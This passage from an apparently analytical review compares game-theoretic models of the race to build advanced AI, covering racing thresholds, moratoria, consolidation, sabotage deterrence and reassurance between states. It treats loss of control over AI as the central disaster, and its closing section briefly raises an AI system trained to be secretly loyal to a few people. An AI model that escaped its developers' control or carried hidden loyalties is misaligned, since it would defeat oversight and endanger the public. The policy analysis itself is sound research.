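For example, suppose that deployment costs 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, each side loses 10 in a disaster, and the winner takes the whole prize. Going first beats going second if the prize is worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than (1 + 0.2 × 10)/0.8 = 3.75. The suicide region is therefore the range from 1.25 to 3.75. If each side loses 100 in a disaster, the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25. The greater danger doesn't make either side more careful, because the lower threshold stays the same, so it only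 adds cases in which they deploy at an expected loss.

Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds its fire survives. There the prize from a first strike would have to exceed 3.75, a threshold that rises with the losses from war. In Tan's race, by contrast, a player gains nothing by waiting, since its rival is certain to deploy.

The result depends heavily on that certainty. Suppose instead that if one side waits, the other deploys with probability p, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. The smallest prize for which a player deploys first is then (1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 × D)/0.8, where D is the loss from a disaster.

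| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Disaster costs 10 | Disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 26.25 |

Even a one in ten chance that the rival will hold back triples the trigger when the disaster is costly enough.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can expect its rival to respond, and a firm that speeds up can expect a race. That threat works only if the rival can retaliate later. In Tan's model, players deploy once and the contest ends, so nobody can punish the one who went first. Tan's winner also takes nearly everything, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms' profits grow as they advance together. Their result doesn't depend on a more frightening disaster, since a disaster in their model costs a firm only its future profits.

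The two accounts might both be right, about different stages of a race. If one project could soon use recursive self-improvement to gain a permanent advantage, the last weeks of the race would look like Tan's model, and the years before would look more like Fudenberg and Koh's. But the stages affect each other. A pledge to go slowly now means less if everyone expects a sprint at the end. Fudenberg and Koh's conclusions may be too hopeful because their model has no finish line.

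The models also differ on what would follow a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of a catastrophe. Tan expects the race to continue much as before unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, for instance through liability rules or a shared prize. The accident might even speed up the race if each side concludes that it must beat a more careless rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that learn the hazard is higher than they thought move towards the region where pacing lasts. Developers' behaviour after such an accident would be useful evidence about which model is closer to the truth.

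### Two states and a moratorium

In the model Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, two states choose between a moratorium and a race that carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent against an equally capable rival that has paused.

The two cost thresholds given earlier, 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win, apply when the states are equal, there is little uncertainty and the winner takes everything. The model's formulas give quite different thresholds in other cases.

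| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, outcome twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| State with a lead of 0.2 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| State 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Uncertainty about the technology helps because it makes a state less sure of winning by cutting corners. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the higher threshold from 8.9 to 2.2, which changes it more than letting the loser keep 30 per cent of the prize does.

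The last two rows matter for the monopolistic path. A lead of 0.2 is more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, but the follower can still win by luck, and cutting corners raises its chance from 12 to 38 per cent. When the harm from a catastrophe would be between 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, and the states don't need to trust each other to reach it. A clear lead therefore removes the trust dilemma, but the follower will still race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be very bad.

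A moratorium in this model lasts only long enough for the states to make the technology safe, and then one of them wins. If the states are equal and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is worth half a safe win to each. Governments that had to give up superintelligence permanently would get less from the bargain, so the thresholds would be higher. The states also move only once, so neither can catch the other cheating and respond, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

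Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has grown since 2023, making a moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and new government AI safety institutes. These show concern, but we cannot learn from a public poll whether the leaders of either state think a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. They also admit that a government facing an election may not act in its country's long-term interest anyway.

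### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Two reports for the research institute RAND disagree about which game the race is, but both find that the risks of racing can favour cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. It assumes that exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the thinking that economies and armies need. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downsides of going faster, both countries accelerate. If the downsides are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Despite the report's title, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for only some values of the advantage and downsides. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to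 Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) concludes that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple formula for the crossover. Suppose that your rival has paused. If you build superintelligence, you gain W with probability 1 − p and lose D with probability p, the chance of doom. If you also pause, nothing happens. You should pause if pD is greater than (1 − p)W, or in other words if

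p > W/(W + D).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma until p reaches 50 per cent. If doom is nine times as bad, that threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. The post's author thinks a ratio of nine is conservative. A commenter objected that a powerful person might hope superintelligence would save them from ageing and death, which would make winning worth far more to them. The outcome depends on how the people deciding weigh doom against winning, which nobody has measured.

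The formula does not include the cost of losing the race to a rival. A country's fear of defeat, however strong, cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country whose rival has paused is in no danger of defeat. This is a good reply to people who say the United States must race because a Chinese victory would be so terrible.

But fear of defeat does raise the trust that each side needs. Suppose that winning has a payoff of 1, doom has a payoff of −9 and the chance of doom is 20 per cent. If defeat has a payoff of −1, a country should pause when it puts the chance of its rival pausing above 44 per cent. If defeat has a payoff of −5, that threshold rises to 71 per cent. If the chance of doom is only 11 per cent, just past the crossover, the threshold is 90 per cent even when defeat has a payoff of −1, and a trust dilemma of that kind is not much easier to escape than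 a prisoner's dilemma.

The same difficulty affects Katzke and Futerman's argument that the race is a trust dilemma and that verification could therefore be "far from perfect" and still work. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other side did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine.

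Yet Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if inspectors convinced it that China's chance of building was below 10 per cent. Both examples are trust dilemmas, but the earlier one requires about 11 per cent confidence in the rival and this one requires 90 per cent. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification need not be perfect, but how good it has to be depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

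Developers' statements about their own wishes don't settle the matter either. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Their answers fit a trust dilemma, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

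How quickly rivals can see and respond to each other may explain part of the disagreement. In a one-off game, a developer that races against a restrained rival keeps whatever it gains. If the rival can respond at once, as in the basic version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cheating gains nothing over an ordinary race, so two firms that prefer pacing can sustain it. If the lag is long enough, cheating becomes worthwhile again. In the earlier example with strong rivalry and a 3 per cent hazard, the limit on this lag was just under 11 months. If rivals can see each other's progress within six months, the firms are in a trust dilemma. If it takes two years, both still prefer pacing to racing, but each does better by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

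## Models of how many developers there are

Most of the models above have two players. The industry has more, and a merger or a government takeover could leave it with only one, so it matters how the pressure to race changes with the number of developers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantified this in November 2026, in the paper on prizes and shared hazard mentioned earlier.

### Three companies and one prize

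The model covers three identical companies during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do a company's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, which always gets 5 per cent. The company picks a fixed share for capability research and gives customers the rest. Its computing power doubles every six months whatever share it picks, and better AI models speed up the research that produces their successors.

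Some of the hazard comes from using a powerful model and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training stronger models and depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A company that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to danger at that level. In the main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only add exposure and make a disaster more likely.

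A disaster at any of the companies destroys the value of all three. If there is no disaster, each company keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize worth three times that value. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize. A company that arrives a year before both rivals has a 55 per cent chance, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

In the table, "common rule" means the single research share that would be best for the three companies jointly. The figures are Gan's, except the 37 months, which follows from his formula for arrival dates.

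| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm its own research risks | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

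If computing power keeps doubling every six months, it grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Even with a research share of 0.06 per cent, each company would by then be putting more computing power into capability research than it owned in total at the start. The slow schedule therefore relies on nearly six more years of rapid growth in computing power, and on nobody outside the rule catching up in that time.

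These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies "for the sake of example", and describes the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as "highly uncertain". Gan assumed the size of the prize and the 50 per cent research share. The results are sensitive to such assumptions. If a head start improved a company's odds half as much, the race would take 29 months and carry a 49 per cent chance of disaster.

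### Impatience, shared danger and the prize

To find out why the companies go so fast, Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the world before a company accepted it. He measures this in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, which is close to the chance of disaster when the numbers are small. The required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 7.5 per cent and a π of one half, this comes to about 8.3 per cent.

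Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that, since companies prefer to have their profits sooner. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points. A disaster would destroy three companies, but each counts only its own loss, so it wants three times as much safety in return for a month's delay. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 points. Under a common rule, only impatience remains, because the companies count all their losses together and a delay that applies to everyone doesn't change who wins.

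The large figure for the contest reflects how Gan calibrated the model. Gan first assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then set κ to make this each company's best choice. At that speed, another month of delay would remove 8.3 per cent of cumulative hazard. Impatience and the externality can only explain why a company would turn down a 0.75 per cent reduction, so the contest has to explain the rest. If companies race because they underestimate the danger, or because they misjudge their own interests as Katja Grace suggests, the same procedure would still attribute their speed to the prize.

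The share of the disaster risk that the contest explains also depends on whether one removes the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the drop to the level under the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the chance to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the drop. The two forces multiply, so removing either one first also removes their joint effect. The contest adds 2.5 points to the safety demanded by a company that counts all the harm its research risks, but 7.5 points if the company counts only a third of it.

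| Contest's share of the extra risk from racing | Disaster chance at full speed 75% | Disaster chance at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

In the less dangerous scenario, the externality is on average the more important of the two. If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the externality are enough in the model to push companies past the 50 per cent research share, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though he points out that the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher. Developers who thought the danger was this low would race even if speed didn't help them win the prize, so an agreement to share it would do little to slow them.

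### Adding companies

Adding companies raises the pressure on each one, because each counts a smaller fraction of the total loss and has more rivals from whom it could take the prize. The next table gives Gan's results for two, three and four companies. Its first row comes from setting N to 1 in his formula.

| Companies | Safety demanded for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
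|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Most of the benefit of consolidation comes from the final merger. Going from three companies to two would lower the chance of disaster by 22 percentage points, and merging the last two would lower it by another 47.

These figures assume that an extra company adds danger only by making everyone hurry. Gan also tries assuming that each company brings a hazard of its own. The incentive to race is then strongest with three companies and weakens as more join, because each company's expected winnings shrink relative to what it keeps whether or not it wins. Companies may therefore slow down a little as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases he calculated.

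*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

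They also find that a firm that achieves artificial general intelligence can expect to gain from it only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In an article by her department, the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to Tan's "suicide region", except that here it depends on the number of firms, which a government could change.

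The same critical number of firms matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence closer, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at that number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can make a less crowded industry safer because firms can spend more on both safety and capability. A government that limited the number of firms might therefore want to support those that remained.

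Competition is dangerous in both models, but for different reasons. In Gan's, each new company brings its own computing power, customers use much of it, and companies can't choose how much to spend on safety. Competition leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose how much to spend on safety, and competition draws resources away from that spending. The agreement is reassuring, but both models also assume that being first is worth a great deal and that each company chooses its strategy only once.

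Adding developers does not always increase the danger in these models, as some cases in the model by Armstrong and colleagues showed. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can cause firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a government project that put safety before speed could lower the risk despite adding a competitor, partly because private firms would respond by taking more care.

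### When one company slows down alone

Suppose one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, the level of the common rule, and its rivals are free to respond. They cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. It is still a large improvement for one company to bring about, but by Gan's formula the company's chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1 per cent.

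Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, if a company can credibly commit to a slower, safer course, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When one company holds back, its rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a disaster and more reason to slow down. But if there are more than two companies, a little extra speed also improves a rival's odds by more than it did before the company held back, which is a reason to speed up.

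With two companies, only the first effect matters, at least for small changes, so if one slows down, the other does too. With three, rivals follow a small slowdown only if the prize is more than three times what each company would keep without it. With four, it must be more than eight times. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is exactly at the threshold for three companies, so a slight slowdown by one has no effect on the others. Nobody knows how large the real prize is relative to the value of coming second, so it is unclear from the models whether rivals would follow a leading company's example.

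Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still chooses its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but in the model companies offset part of the benefit by doing more capability research. If each company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, it would also raise the share for capability research to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of disaster would fall only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if companies devoted the same share to safety under a common rule.

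Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, since each company would gain by breaking it. This conclusion depends partly on his assumption that companies never revise their research share, which leaves them unable to punish a rival for breaking the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish rivals, and this is how they sustain pacing at intermediate hazards. Audits might help support such a slowdown if they showed rivals how fast each company was moving, but Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

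### Publishing every finding at once

Apart from a common rule, only complete openness stops the race in Gan's model. Every company would publish its capability findings immediately, and all of them would build on the same knowledge. None could then get ahead, so there would be no contest for the prize.

Openness also removes the hazard externality. A company working separately gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival when it speeds up, but bears only part of the harm it risks. If the companies share everything, each one's research is a third of the common effort, so it brings arrival forward by only a third as much. Its effects on the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, so the company weighs them as the whole industry would. Removing the contest alone leaves each company's research share at 0.33 per cent, while full openness lowers the average to 0.06 per cent,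 the same as under the common rule.

Real open releases fall well short of this. A company that publishes a model months after building it keeps a head start for those months, which brings back part of the contest. Companies that release a model may also keep the research that would produce the next one private. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what domestic companies publish, and people who might use the findings to do harm. Openness would also need to be enforced, because a company that secretly held back one important discovery would regain an advantage over everyone else.

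The AI Futures Project proposes a more limited use of the same idea. It would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research, starting at perhaps 5 per cent and rising to 25, and to publish the results and most of the code. Regulators would not need to tell safety research from capability research, which would be hard, because a company that used the reserved computing power to improve its models would fund the work alone and share the benefit with all its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems they run.

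### A single developer

With only one company, Gan's formula has no contest or externality between companies, only impatience. The 6 per cent chance of disaster in the first row of the table above therefore depends on the developer being patient enough to discount the future at only 3 per cent a year. A lone company delays until another month would remove less hazard than its monthly discount rate, so Gan's other results also show what a less patient company would do.

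| Yearly discount rate of a lone developer | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 69 months | 6% |
| 9% | 55 months | 12% |
| 33% | 37 months | 33% |
| 99% | 18 months | 75% |

A discount rate of 9 per cent, which would not be unusual for a company, doubles the risk. But a lone developer would need to discount the future at almost 100 per cent a year to go as fast as three racing companies, so in the model a monopoly is much safer even if its owners are fairly impatient.

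Like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the developer ignores losses to the public. It slows down only until further delay is no longer worth the lost profit, and at that point the chance of permanently losing control of AI is still about one in 17. A single developer would therefore need regulation, or owners who cared about more than the value of the company.

A bigger problem is that 69 months is far longer than any lead a real project is likely to have. If a rival outside the model limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a 47 per cent chance of disaster, and a lone developer faces the same risk. This figure assumes that safety research stays at 5 per cent of computing power, but a monopolist could use its lead much better than that.

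*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a single company that may delay each advance by up to a year. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep to that schedule, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety research. In one version the chance of disaster falls to 8 per cent, even though safety research is less productive than in Gan's main scenario. But customers get nothing for the first two years, which would be very hard for a company that depends on their money. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, a less demanding version needs only seven and a half months of preparation.

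A company could also do more safety work without any delay by taking computing power from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that this would lower the chance of disaster from 75 to 51 per cent and reduce the services customers receive during the takeoff period by 11.5 per cent.

All of this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these terms. In the scenario with a year's delay, the company must also keep the monthly hazard below roughly 1 per cent. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no division of computing power meets both limits. A monopolist with a one-year lead would then have to accept more danger or let its rival catch up.

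The models also keep the number of developers fixed, although a company that slowed down for years would give newcomers a long time to enter. *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that merging the western projects might reduce racing among them by less than one would first expect. Gan's model treats loss of control over AI as the only disaster, so it counts the outcome as a success if a lone developer keeps control of its AI and uses it to seize power.

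## Whether rivals would let one project win

In Gan's model, a single patient developer is much safer than several racing ones. But the model leaves out foreign governments, which might steal from the developer, attack it or start their own projects, and the monopolistic path depends on how they would behave. For that path to work, one project must be able to gain and keep a large lead, its leaders must use the lead for safety work, and other states must find the prospect of its winning tolerable enough not to stop it.

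### The case for an American project

Aschenbrenner made this case in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard so that it would be comfortably ahead when AI systems began to do AI research. It could then "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety (quoted in Rendall et al.) and oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme. It described the goal as "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, a different goal from gaining time for safety.

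The US government has since described AI as a race, but it has not brought development into one project. In September 2026 President Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but that month's accord was with six separate companies. The government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which it would be unlikely to do if it were set on a monopoly. For example, it let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

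Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to build it first. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that a race is under way. A crash programme in the United States, meant to beat China, could therefore push China into racing.

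### Winning a lead and keeping it

The United States might extend its lead fastest by pooling its companies' chips in one project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought point out that going faster now could reduce racing later, because a country with a bigger lead can slow down at the dangerous stage and still stay ahead. But China might merge its own projects in response, and if it did so more efficiently, the American lead would shrink. A single government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. China might also try to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

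A faster project might not gain a decisive lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves gradually, other states can roughly keep up, or at least notice that they are falling behind early enough to interfere. A decisive lead would therefore probably require a sudden jump in capability.

The project would also have to prevent theft of its models. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes RAND researchers' five levels of security for AI models. A project that had to keep out China would need the highest, which protects against spy agencies with more than a thousand people working on such operations. Staffing such a project would be difficult. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and the government might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University,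 predicted that engineers who were told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, replied that only small groups need direct access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Everyone else could work under ordinary conditions. This makes the staffing problem much easier, but it protects the weights better than the ideas behind the model, which many more people would know.

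### Spending the lead on safety

A government with a lead might not use it as Aschenbrenner hoped. Hadshar and Davidson note that if the United States merged its projects to beat China, its politicians would find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even if they had more time to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

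In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a clear lead may pause while its rival races, but only if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the value of winning. The people most eager to fund a crash programme may be the least likely to hold that view.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it risks war, loss of control and the concentration of power. Superintelligence would give that advantage only if it could overcome other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons before anyone else caught up. That implies very rapid progress at the end, when engineers would have little time to check whether their methods of control still worked, and even less if they were racing.

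A rival might attack long before that point. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, which they think very unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but this requires a race so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

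China will keep up if it can steal the project's work, and it has more reason to attack if it cannot. Better security may therefore make war more likely, and gathering the project in one place to protect it also makes it an easier target. A rival might steal enough to stay hopeful without catching up, which could avoid both outcomes, but a leader could hardly plan on that.

Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited strike, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly turned to military conflict. The war game is weak evidence because its players risked nothing.

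There are good reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not work, and that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Either country seems unlikely to go to war over what looks like harmless research. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, states have less to gain from racing and less to fear from losing, though they could still act on a mistaken fear.

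Rendall and colleagues think rivals would be more likely to attack the leading project if its systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. This is a serious problem for the monopolistic path, because the leader would want to pause at that same point to work on safety, and each month of the pause would give its rivals another month in which to attack.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

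A rival may be able to sabotage an AI project instead of going to war or surrendering. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can do this fairly easily. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. A rival that expects either outcome will try to disable the project before it succeeds. If every state knows this, none will try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position and only have to recognise it.

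They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify it. Yet their own standoff would need a good deal of cooperation. States would have to tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They compare the agreement not to fortify with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Because they do not expect the standoff to last for decades, deterrence looks more like a forceful way onto the cooperative path than an alternative to it.

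A threat to respond to a rival's progress in AI depends on detecting that progress, which is much harder than detecting a nuclear strike. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, and that tests of their abilities are often wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that automated research might fit ten years of progress into one. In that case, a state that took three months to notice would miss two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace.

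According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), nobody knows where states would draw their red lines for attacking a rival's project, and a gap of only several months between rivals could lead to strikes. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could draw a useful line. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one said that as a red line becomes more concrete, it has less to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. For example, a limit on the size of training runs is fairly easy to check but would miss a breakthrough in method. A ban on AI that improves AI would catch it, but might also cover ordinary programming tools. The researchers were discussing safety rules, not threats between states, but a state that threatens sabotage faces the same choice, with more at stake if it gets the line wrong.

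The standoff could also escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other covert interference, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Better protection could therefore make the standoff more dangerous. The most nervous state would decide when the attacks began, since a project is at risk if any one rival finds it unacceptable.

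Deterrence also becomes harder as developers need less computing power or learn to spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors, which could check a site without revealing its secrets, would help. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. In another paper, Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, conclude that deterrence could slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently.

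The threat of sabotage is a good reason to doubt the monopolistic path, because one successful attack could end a monopoly. It gives little reason to expect a stable peace, since a standoff lasts only if every state keeps judging the others correctly.

### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

The leader could try to make an attack unnecessary by promising not to use its power against other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether anyone would believe such a promise from the United States. The main difficulty is that the United States would have to keep the promise after becoming far more powerful, when breaking it might do the country little harm. Governments also change, so China may learn little from one president's sincere promise about what the next president will do.

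A state can sometimes prove its intentions by spending money on them, but that works poorly here because an aggressive state would willingly spend just as much. It would gain even more than a peaceful state from being left alone until it was dominant. Public promises are also weak evidence, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to once the United States was dominant.

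Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would get back only if it kept its word, though dominance might be worth more than any deposit. Alternatively, American developers could build systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival. Rivals would have to verify three things, and nobody can yet verify all of them: that the systems would refuse, that no others existed in secret, and that these systems would not help build successors without the same limits.

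A rival could have reason to attack even if it is unsure that it would otherwise be destroyed. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can make any country dominant, that the United States is on course for dominance, and that the United States would use its power to destroy others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival counts its own destruction as a loss of 100 and that an attack would prevent it half the time. If the attack itself brings a loss of 20, the rival attacks when it puts the chance of being destroyed otherwise above 40 per cent. If the attack brings a loss of only 5, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

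| Dominance is possible | US is on course for it | US would use it to destroy | Chance of destruction | If an attack costs 20 | If an attack costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% | Attacks | Attacks |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% | Waits | Attacks |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% | Waits | Attacks |
| 80% | 80% | 15% | 10% | Waits | Waits |

When an attack has serious downsides for the attacker, a modest improvement in trust is enough to prevent it (first two rows). When it has few downsides, the United States has to be very convincing. (In the last row, the exact chance is 9.6 per cent, just under the threshold.) The deterrence argument is plausible because sabotage has few downsides for the attacker, but this also makes reassurance much harder. Reassurance would probably work best against open war, which is also the most important thing to prevent.

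### Merging the Western projects

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging all Western projects into one would do more harm than good, and they think nobody should be confident of the opposite.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could arguably have much of the same effect. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers by building safer products. A single project would not face these pressures, and its internal teams might still race each other.

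The effect on security is uncertain too. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. The government could instead protect several companies or set strict standards for them. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to make China speed up and try harder to steal the technology, though they acknowledge that China might lack the chips to respond.

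Their main objection is the concentration of power. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing, such as an AI system trained to be secretly loyal to a few people. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and would be closer to the government. It could let many companies sell versions of its models, but its leaders could reverse that policy far more easily than they could suppress real competitors.

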